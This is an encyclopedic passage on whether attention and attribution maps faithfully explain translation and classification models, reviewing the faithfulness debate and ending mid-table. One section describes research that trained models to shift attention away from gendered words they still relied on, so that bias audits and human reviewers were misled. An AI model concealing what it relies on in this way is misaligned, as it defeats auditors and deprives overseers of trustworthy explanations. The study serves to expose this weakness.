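# Reliability of attention and attribution maps as explanations of neural sequence models

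## What attention and attribution maps are, and what they are asked to explain

Attention maps and attribution maps are tables of scores, usually shown as heatmaps, that people read as a record of which input words a neural network used to produce an output. These networks are sequence models, which take in a string of text and produce another, as translation systems and chatbots do. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output from those numbers. People use maps as a shortcut, taking a dark cell over a word as a sign that the word mattered. Researchers have argued for years over whether that interpretation is correct.

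In an English subtitle, someone asks "Have we got her report?" and the answer is "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." French has no neuter pronoun, so "it" has to become *il* for a masculine noun or *elle* for a feminine one. "Report" becomes *rapport*, which is masculine, so the correct pronoun here is *il*. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, took this exchange from a collection in which professional translators had marked the words that helped them choose. They gave it to a translation model along with the preceding sentences in both languages, and the model wrote *elle*. People use attention and attribution maps to try to find out whether a choice like this depended on *rapport*, on "her", or on nothing in the earlier sentences.

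### From tokens to predictions

A sequence model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a learned table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture that most language models have followed since. The original Transformer's embeddings have 512 entries. The model adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, because the rest of the computation would otherwise ignore word order.

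The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes vectors from different positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input, so a token's own information can also reach later layers directly. Only attention moves information between positions, so if *rapport* influenced the pronoun, some of that influence had to pass through attention. This is a large part of why the attention weights look like a natural place to search for an explanation.

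Translation models of this design have an encoder, which turns the source text into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, the decoder takes in the tokens so far, and a linear map and a normalising function convert its final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. Once the French output has reached *Oui* and the comma, the next step gives some probability to *il* and some to *elle*, and the example concerns which of these probabilities is larger.

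### The attention formula

Vaswani and colleagues define attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The model multiplies the vectors at its positions by three learned matrices to obtain queries, keys and values. $Q$ holds the queries as rows, $K$ the keys and $V$ the values. $K^{T}$ is the transpose of $K$, so the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $QK^{T}$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, a single number that measures how well the two match. The symbol $d$ stands for the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the original model. The softmax function exponentiates every entry of a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to 1. For a single position $i$ this comes to

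$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j.$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $o_i$ is the vector that position $i$ receives. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1. Without this division, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

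An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the value vectors $v_j$ that they multiply. A position with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing to $o_i$, but its cell in the heatmap is still dark.

A layer also runs this computation several times in parallel. Each run is an attention head with its own three matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and passes them through one more learned matrix. The original model has eight heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure, and suggested that the design could also make models more interpretable.

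### Three kinds of attention, three heatmaps

An encoder-decoder model uses the formula in three places, which differ in where the queries come from and where the keys and values do. The last column below gives the cell to inspect in the running example, assuming the model also received the earlier sentence.

| Kind | Queries from | Keys and values from | Cell of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | source text | source text | row "it", column "report" |
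| Decoder cross-attention | translation so far | source text | row that predicts *il*, column "report" |
| Decoder self-attention | translation so far | translation so far | row that predicts *il*, column *rapport* |

The heatmap has a row for every query position and a column for every key position, with each cell shaded by its weight. The oldest such heatmaps show cross-attention. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) contains heatmaps from a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. Each row shows the weights of one French word over the English sentence. For "the man", which becomes *l'homme*, the row for *l'* put weight on both "the" and "man". This makes grammatical sense, since the French article can be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* depending on the word that follows, and sensible patterns like this helped make the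 heatmaps persuasive.

Half of the heatmap for decoder self-attention is blank because the decoder must not use tokens that it has yet to produce. The model sets those scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. The labels can also mislead, because the model predicts *il* from the position whose input is the preceding token, here the comma after *Oui*. The row where *il* is the input shows weights that the model computed after it had chosen *il*. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) therefore indexes French or German tokens by the step that predicts them, and adds a separate entry for the antecedent as an input.

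With six layers of eight heads, each of the three kinds of attention yields 48 maps, so one sentence pair produces 144. Because that is too many to look through, researchers usually average them. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses "attention weights" to mean an average over heads. Suppose that one head puts 0.90 of its weight on *rapport* while the other seven put 0.01 there. The average is about 0.12, the same as if all eight heads had put 0.12 there, so it doesn't show that one head stands out and may be carrying the gender of the noun. Mąka and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a small English-German model, where only one of 48 encoder heads gave high weight from an English pronoun to its antecedent, the noun it refers to.

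Averaging over layers also hides a change in what each column represents. In the first layer, the column "report" stands for the word's own embedding. By the fifth layer, the vector at that position also contains information from other positions, so a weight on it is only partly a weight on the word "report". Mąka and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that input tokens keep their identity through the layers of a Transformer, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

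Another approach is to select individual heads instead of averaging them. For each kind of attention, Yin and colleagues report the best match with the translators' marks that any head in any layer reached. This avoids diluting the specialised heads, but choosing the best of 48 heads inflates its score, and the output need not depend on that head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe plain averages as unreliable and instead learn how much weight to give each head from the measured effects of removing tokens.

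### Attribution maps

An attribution map estimates how much each input token contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability of *il* or the margin between *il* and *elle*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers two large families of attribution methods: some use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a slight change in the input, while others remove or disturb tokens and record the effect. Attention maps are not tied to a chosen output in this way. The decoder computes its attention weights before it computes probabilities for the next token, so the weights are the same for *il* and *elle* and cannot show which of the two a given word favoured. An attribution map can show this because it is computed separately for each output. Attention and attribution scores can also differ in practice. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020),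 which computes attribution for individual connections inside the language model BERT, gives an example in which the separator token exchanges large attention weights with other tokens but gets little attribution. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, list attention weights and attribution as separate ways of finding important input features. Software such as the Python library *Inseq* (2023) lets users run many attribution methods on the same translation or language model.

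### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations its usual form. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A map over words is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the output depended on.

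Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers. The maps for correct answers can therefore be plausible without being faithful, and users' better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness.

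The pronoun example can also illustrate the reverse case, a faithful map that looks wrong. Suppose the model wrote *elle* because of "her" in "her report". A faithful map would then be darkest on "her". A translator would find this absurd, since the gender of *rapport* doesn't depend on who owns the report, but an engineer would need this map to repair the model. A map that highlighted "report" would please the translator and mislead the engineer. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is more harmful in other settings. Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

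Human annotations can therefore measure only plausibility, not faithfulness. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) measures plausibility by comparing the context words that its method extracts from a translation model with the words that people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a map is for a given model, task or type of input.

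### Translation with context

A model that receives only "Yes, it's in the infirmary already" cannot tell which French pronoun should translate "it", and can at best favour the more common one. Context-aware translation models also receive neighbouring sentences. They are useful for testing maps because people often know which earlier word should have determined the pronoun.

The simplest set-up is concatenation. Tiedemann and Scherrer (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context*, left the network as it was and changed its input. In one version, they put the previous German sentence before the current one, with either a prefix on every context word or a break token between the sentences. In the other, they joined two sentences on both the source and target sides, so that the model translated the pair. They then read the attention weights to see whether the model used the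 extra sentence. In the version that extended only the source, about 7.1% of the weight went to the extra sentence. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because most words need no context, so a small share could be right, and because it doesn't show whether the context changed any translation.

The alternative is a separate context encoder. Voita and colleagues encoded the previous English sentence apart from the current one and let the two meet in a single layer. There, for each source position $i$, the model combines a vector from ordinary self-attention with a vector from attention to the context:

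$$c_i=g_i\odot c_i^{\text{self}}+(1-g_i)\odot c_i^{\text{context}}.$$

The gate $g_i$ is a vector of learned, input-dependent numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Voita and colleagues chose this design partly to make analysis easier, since information from the context can enter only through that one layer, whereas in a concatenation model it can travel through every layer. The attention weights in the context layer still don't fully show how much the context contributes, because little of it gets through where the gate is close to 1, whatever the attention weights are.

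In Voita and colleagues' own 2018 comparison, the separate encoder gave slightly better translations than concatenation. Concatenation later became more common because it was simple and worked well. *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025) surveys the more recent move to large language models that translate from a prompt or after further training. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), the Maastricht group behind the 2024 study of pronoun heads, say in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* that such models now give the best results in context-aware translation. These models have a decoder but no encoder, and they process the English sentences and their translations as one long sequence. The three kinds of attention therefore become one, and the cell that links "it" to "report" is in the same map as the cell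 that links *il* to *rapport*, with half of that map blank.

Context can come from either language. Source context is the earlier sentences in the original, here "Have we got her report?", and target context is their translation, *On dispose de son rapport ?* Target context is the more reliable guide to French gender. "Report" has no gender, and Yin and colleagues point out that an English noun may have several French translations that differ in gender. Only the translation shows which noun the pronoun must agree with.

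"It" and "report" refer to the same thing, a relation called coreference, and "report" is the antecedent of "it". Lexical cohesion also crosses sentence boundaries, but it concerns word choice. If a translation renders "report" as *rapport* in one sentence and *compte rendu* in the next, each sentence may be fine, but the reader may still wonder whether there are two documents.

Quality scores such as BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation, hardly change when one pronoun is wrong, so researchers use contrastive test sets. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) presents one with 12,000 English-German examples, 4,000 for each of the pronouns *er*, *sie* and *es*. In one example, "It could get tangled in your hair" follows a sentence about a bat. *Fledermaus* (bat) is feminine, so the correct German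 begins with *Sie*, and the test adds two incorrect versions that begin with *Er* and *Es*. The model computes a probability for each version rather than generating a translation, and the example counts as correct if the correct version gets the highest probability. In 9,600 of the 12,000 examples, the antecedent is outside the current sentence. Comparable tests exist for cohesion. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) describes an English-Russian set with about 2,000 cohesion examples.

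Müller and colleagues caution that a model that ranks the translations correctly might still produce a quite different sentence when translating by itself. They also note that the test gives the model a human translation as target context, whereas in real use it would have its own earlier output. A model that always preferred *il* would also pass the "report" example without using *rapport*. Its accuracy on that example would match that of a model that had resolved the coreference, and maps are supposed to distinguish the two.

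### Four views

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed a debate across several research communities that often had little contact with each other. Sceptics hold that raw attention weights do not explain predictions, because a word can receive a large weight even when the output does not depend on it. Defenders reply that the weights are still informative, at least for some tasks and some heads. Others accept that raw weights mislead but expect corrected weights to be trustworthy, for instance once the score accounts for the size of the value vectors. Still others would replace attention maps with attribution computed from the output as the explanation.

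## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

If an attention map explains a prediction, the prediction should depend most on the words with the largest weights, and a very different map should go with a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation* and found that neither holds consistently. They dispute the faithfulness of attention maps, not their plausibility, and accept that attention makes models more accurate.

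### Attention compared with gradients and removals

Jain and Wallace mostly studied BiLSTMs (bidirectional long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design that reads a text once in each direction. For each word $t$, the network produces a vector $h_t$ that can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then assigns weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1, and the prediction is

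$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ holds learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. Each text has only one set of weights, so nobody has to choose between heads or layers.

They trained these models to classify texts, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For every test example, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with one by gradient and one by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word (leave-one-out). They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

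| Test examples | BiLSTM attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model's attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| News articles (AG News), world | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
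| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), neutral | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. For the baseball posts they agree on about 54%. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately, so $h_t$ contains information only about word $t$. Agreement is much higher in that model. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in BiLSTMs because the network mixes information from different words before attention is applied, while the heatmap displays the weights over the original words.

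Low correlations show that attention is unfaithful only if gradients and leave-one-out scores measure importance better than attention does. Jain and Wallace don't treat either as ground truth, but they point out that the two agree with each other considerably more than attention agrees with either, except on SNLI. Another difficulty is that Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally. In a review of 180 words, two rankings could agree on the five words that matter and still score close to zero because they order the other 175 differently. Jain and Wallace reply that noise from unimportant words should also have lowered the scores of the averaging model, but they accept that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

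### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next kept the trained network and its vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out in the original map, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The median change from shuffling was 0.006. Shuffling also changed the output little for many texts in the other datasets, even when a single word had held a large share of the attention. But it changed the prediction a lot for hospital notes that the model had classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in such notes are almost conclusive.

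The argument from this test is that a large weight on a word can't be the reason for a prediction if moving the weight elsewhere makes no difference. This assumes that the vectors at different positions differ enough for the move to matter. In a BiLSTM, the vectors at other positions may already contain information from "waste", in which case a small change in the prediction doesn't show that the model ignored the word. The heatmap would still mislead, because a reader can't tell which other words' information is in the vector that receives the weight.

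For the final test, Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In its simplest form, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha},\hat{\alpha})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}),\hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ are the original weights and $\tilde{\alpha}$ the new ones. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they have no word in common. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. Jain and Wallace set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. On many examples, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, it found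 weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction remained 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so neither map explains it.

This argument holds only if a prediction has just one correct explanation. Jain and Wallace concede that there may be several, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation. The test shows that the model could have reached its prediction with other weights, but not that the weights it used played no part. *Attention Is Not Explanation* started a long debate on this point, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

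### Erasing the highest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models applied their final attention layer to sentences, and others applied a single attention layer to all the words.

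Serrano and Smith first erased one sentence at a time in recurrent models with sentence-level attention. In 8 to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision but erasing a random one did not. The reverse was rarer, so the weights contained some information about importance. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith because the models typically weighted ten or fewer sentences.

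They then erased items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. For comparison, they repeated this with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention ranking often needed fewer erasures than the random ranking but more than the gradient ranking. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention in more than half of the documents.

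The number of erasures was also high in absolute terms. Models with word-level attention often worked on hundreds of tokens, and many decisions did not change until a large fraction of the tokens had been erased. In several of Serrano and Smith's plotted distributions, the median or even the lower quartile of this fraction was at or near 1. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

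If a model's decision changes only after many removals, that isn't in itself evidence against attention. When a reviewer makes the same complaint in six sentences, the model may still give the right rating after any five are removed. The comparison with gradients is better evidence because both rankings are tested on the same document, with the same redundancy. It somewhat favours the gradient, though, because the gradient ranking is computed from the decision that the test is meant to change, and the attention weights are not.

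Serrano and Smith also varied how much the network mixed words before attention. When it combined each word only with its near neighbours, decisions changed much sooner than in recurrent models. When it did no mixing at all, decisions changed sooner still, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging model. Both studies suggest that attention weights are more reliable when each vector still represents mainly its own word. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance, but noisily.

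### Counterfactual attention in translation

These studies left out translation, where a model chooses from a whole vocabulary at every step. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a recurrent German-English model and altered its attention to the source sentence at one output step at a time. They looked for weights that no longer singled out the source word that had received the most attention but still produced the same token. In one sentence, the model translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" while attending mostly to *verfügbar*. It still produced "accessible" when they removed all the weight from *verfügbar* and gave the most to *alle* ("everyone").

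They tried three alterations and counted how often the output token stayed the same, with separate counts for function words, such as "the" and "of", and content words.

| Alteration | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three works | 68% | 21% |

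Function words made up 68% of the output, so the bottom row comes to about 53% of all tokens. Moradi and colleagues note that the true share must be at least this high, since they tried only three of the many possible alterations. The figure was 94% for the token that ends a sentence, which suggests that attention maps are poorly suited to explaining why a translation stops too early. Pronouns count as function words here, and "it" survived in 72% of its 2,089 occurrences. Explaining a pronoun from its row in a heatmap is therefore risky, although the study used single sentences and did not examine antecedents.

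Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference between function words and content words to the decoder, which can often predict a function word from the translation so far. But the decoder still needed information from the source. When they set all the attention weights to zero, the predictions stayed the same for only 9% of function words, all of them commas, and for no content words.

The results for content words are much weaker evidence against attention as an explanation. The three alterations failed for 79% of them, and when the model received only the vector with the largest weight, it still produced 83% of them. Equal weights are also a weak alternative explanation, because the original top word still receives a share of the weight. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions, and their figures support this far better for function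 words than for content words.

### Models trained to hide what they use

In all these tests, researchers altered the weights after training, so the models never produced the misleading maps themselves. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, criticised Jain and Wallace on these grounds and made a similar point about Serrano and Smith. They trained models whose own maps were misleading. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

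$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}-\lambda\log(1-s).$$

Here $s$ is the total attention on a list of chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero when $s$ is small and grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss by moving attention away from the chosen words, even if it still uses them to make predictions.

In one task, the model had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "Ms." and "he" would help predict the occupation, and then penalised attention to those words. In a second task, the model had to identify a person's gender, and they penalised attention to the pronouns that determined the answer. In a third, it had to judge a film review that came with an unrelated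 sentence from Wikipedia, and they penalised attention to the entire review. The table gives results for $\lambda=0.1$, with attention averaged over heads for BERT, a pretrained Transformer.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
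| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

The inference is that a model must still be using the words if it is much more accurate than a model without them. The clearest case is BERT, which classified 90.9% of the film reviews correctly while giving almost all its attention to a sentence irrelevant to the answer. However, the BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on the same task when its attention was moved away from the words.

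Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which models kept using words they were penalised for attending to. A BiLSTM can pass information from a penalised word to its neighbours before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention weights on pronouns to zero after training, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words made the penalised words' vectors larger instead, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

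The method also worked on another recurrent model, which translated between English and German. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the source word that corresponded to each output word. The share of attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the share to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6, which was still better than the 18.5 scored by a model that attended equally to all source words.

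They then showed three graduate students heatmaps from the occupation models, with 50 biographies per model, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. The students gave the manipulated maps an average of 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps.

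This matters for audits because De-Arteaga and colleagues had used attention to gendered words as evidence of bias in occupation classifiers. A developer who expected such an audit could train a model to pass it without making the model fairer. Low attention to "Ms." therefore doesn't show that a model is unbiased, at least when the auditor doesn't know how the developer trained it. Extending this conclusion to models that nobody trained to deceive requires a further assumption. The ordinary BiLSTM put about half of its attention on gendered words and did use them, so an auditor would have been right to treat its attention map as a warning.

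### Later tests on transformers

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mainly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a Transformer has many. Pruthi and colleagues included BERT, but modified it so that the penalised words and the other words couldn't exchange information.

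The shuffling result for recurrent models does not carry over directly to Transformers. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation Transformer. Performance dropped substantially, even when BERT classified single texts, the kind of task on which recurrent models had lost little. But shuffling the weights in several layers disrupts the flow of information through the whole network. The drop therefore shows that a Transformer needs its attention weights, but not that the largest weight marks the word that decided the output.

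A gentler intervention had a smaller effect. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights that a pretrained Transformer computes for each input with constant weights, averaged over many inputs. Unlike shuffling, this preserves patterns common to most sentences, such as attention to the previous token. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the baseline, and replacing half of the attention matrices reduced it little or not at all. Where constant weights work just as well, the distinctive features of one sentence's attention map can't have been essential to the model's performance. However, the better models lost more performance, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

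Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead. In four small generative language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters, they added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which other experiments had suggested might help the models retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, with a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so it may not have occurred at the longer distances. They also changed all heads at once, so their results are weak evidence about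 any single head.

Dangal and Shakya offer a retrieval test as further evidence, but its result counts against their case. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller LLaMA. They consider this the opposite of what attention would predict, but attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT, so OPT should do better if attention matters.

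*Contribution Weights* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison as Serrano and Smith, but on Transformer language models. It ranks tokens by several scores, removes them at increasing rates and measures the effect on the model's output, including on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Raw attention weights predicted the effect of removal less well than a score that also takes into account the size and direction of each token's contribution, at every removal rate and for every model and dataset tested. The comparison does not assume that a prediction has only one explanation, so it is better evidence against raw weights than the searches for alternative maps. But the better score is partly built from attention weights, so the result supports correcting the weights as much as abandoning them.

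## The case that attention weights are informative

The first evidence that attention weights are informative came from translation, where they resembled word alignments. A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it translates, and earlier statistical systems relied on these links. The recurrent network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* was trained without alignments. Yet when it translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, its largest weights ran backwards through the English phrase, from "Area" for *zone* to "European" for *européenne*. This evidence was thin, however, since it consisted of heatmaps for four sentences.

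### How closely attention follows word alignment

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how closely attention matched word alignment in six translation directions, to and from English for Czech, Russian and German. They used a standard program, fast-align, to align each source sentence with the model's translation, then counted how often the source word it chose also received the most attention. The two agreed for 72.5 to 78.0% of words in five directions, but for only 14.9% from German into English. In the paper's German-English heatmap, all the alignment points appear to be off by one position, although the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for this. Possibly the vector at each position also contained information about neighbouring words, so the model could find what it needed one position away.

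In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) compared attention with human alignments of 508 German-English sentence pairs. They treated the most attended source word as the aligned one and computed the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement. One of their two recurrent models scored 0.60. The other, which also translated better, scored 0.37, close to the 0.31 of the alignment program GIZA++. The mismatch that Koehn and Knowles found is therefore probably due to their German-English model, not the language pair.

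Attention followed the human alignments most closely for nouns. For verbs the average discrepancy was almost twice as large, yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns. Ghader and Monz infer that a model needs other parts of the sentence to translate a verb. Koehn and Knowles suggest that a verb's subject and object may help determine its meaning. If so, the weights are informative precisely where they depart from the alignment. But the decoder may also have predicted many verbs from the English it had already produced, in which case the attention for those verbs mattered little.

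An alignment records which words correspond, not which words the model used, so agreement with it is evidence that the attention weights are plausible. The agreement still shows that the weights are far from arbitrary.

### One explanation among several

Jain and Wallace argued that attention can't explain a prediction if very different weights would lead to the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention weights can be *an* explanation without being the only one. The classifier reduces each film review, which averages 179 tokens in the data, to a single number, so many sets of weights will produce nearly the same number.

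Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative attention weights. The search chose new weights separately for each text and bypassed the attention layer that normally computes them, whose parameters had been learned together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternative weights by itself, let alone for every text with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that convincing alternatives must come from such a model.

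They therefore ran four tests of their own, using the same BiLSTM design and six of the same datasets, all with two possible labels. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

### Equal weights and different starting points

The simplest test replaced the learned attention with equal weights on every word and trained the model again.

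| Task | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention made almost no difference on the news articles and newsgroup posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these tasks can't settle the dispute, because altering the weights should have little effect on predictions when the model didn't need them. They dropped both tasks and kept SST as a borderline case. This is a fair criticism of the sceptics' choice of data, but it does little to help someone who uses a news classifier. The heatmap for such a model looks as informative as any other, and the user can only find out that it isn't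 by retraining the model with equal weights.

Next they trained the model eight times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameter values, to see how much attention varies between models when nobody is trying to change it. On SST the weights hardly varied. On hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis they varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less surprising. An attention map therefore describes one particular network and may not hold for a retrained copy. The maps can still be faithful despite this variation, since two networks may really use different words.

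### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights from the trained BiLSTM and used them in a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark important words, they should help this model too. The last column of the table gives results for weights from an adversary, a model they trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights.

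| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple model learned | Weights from the BiLSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
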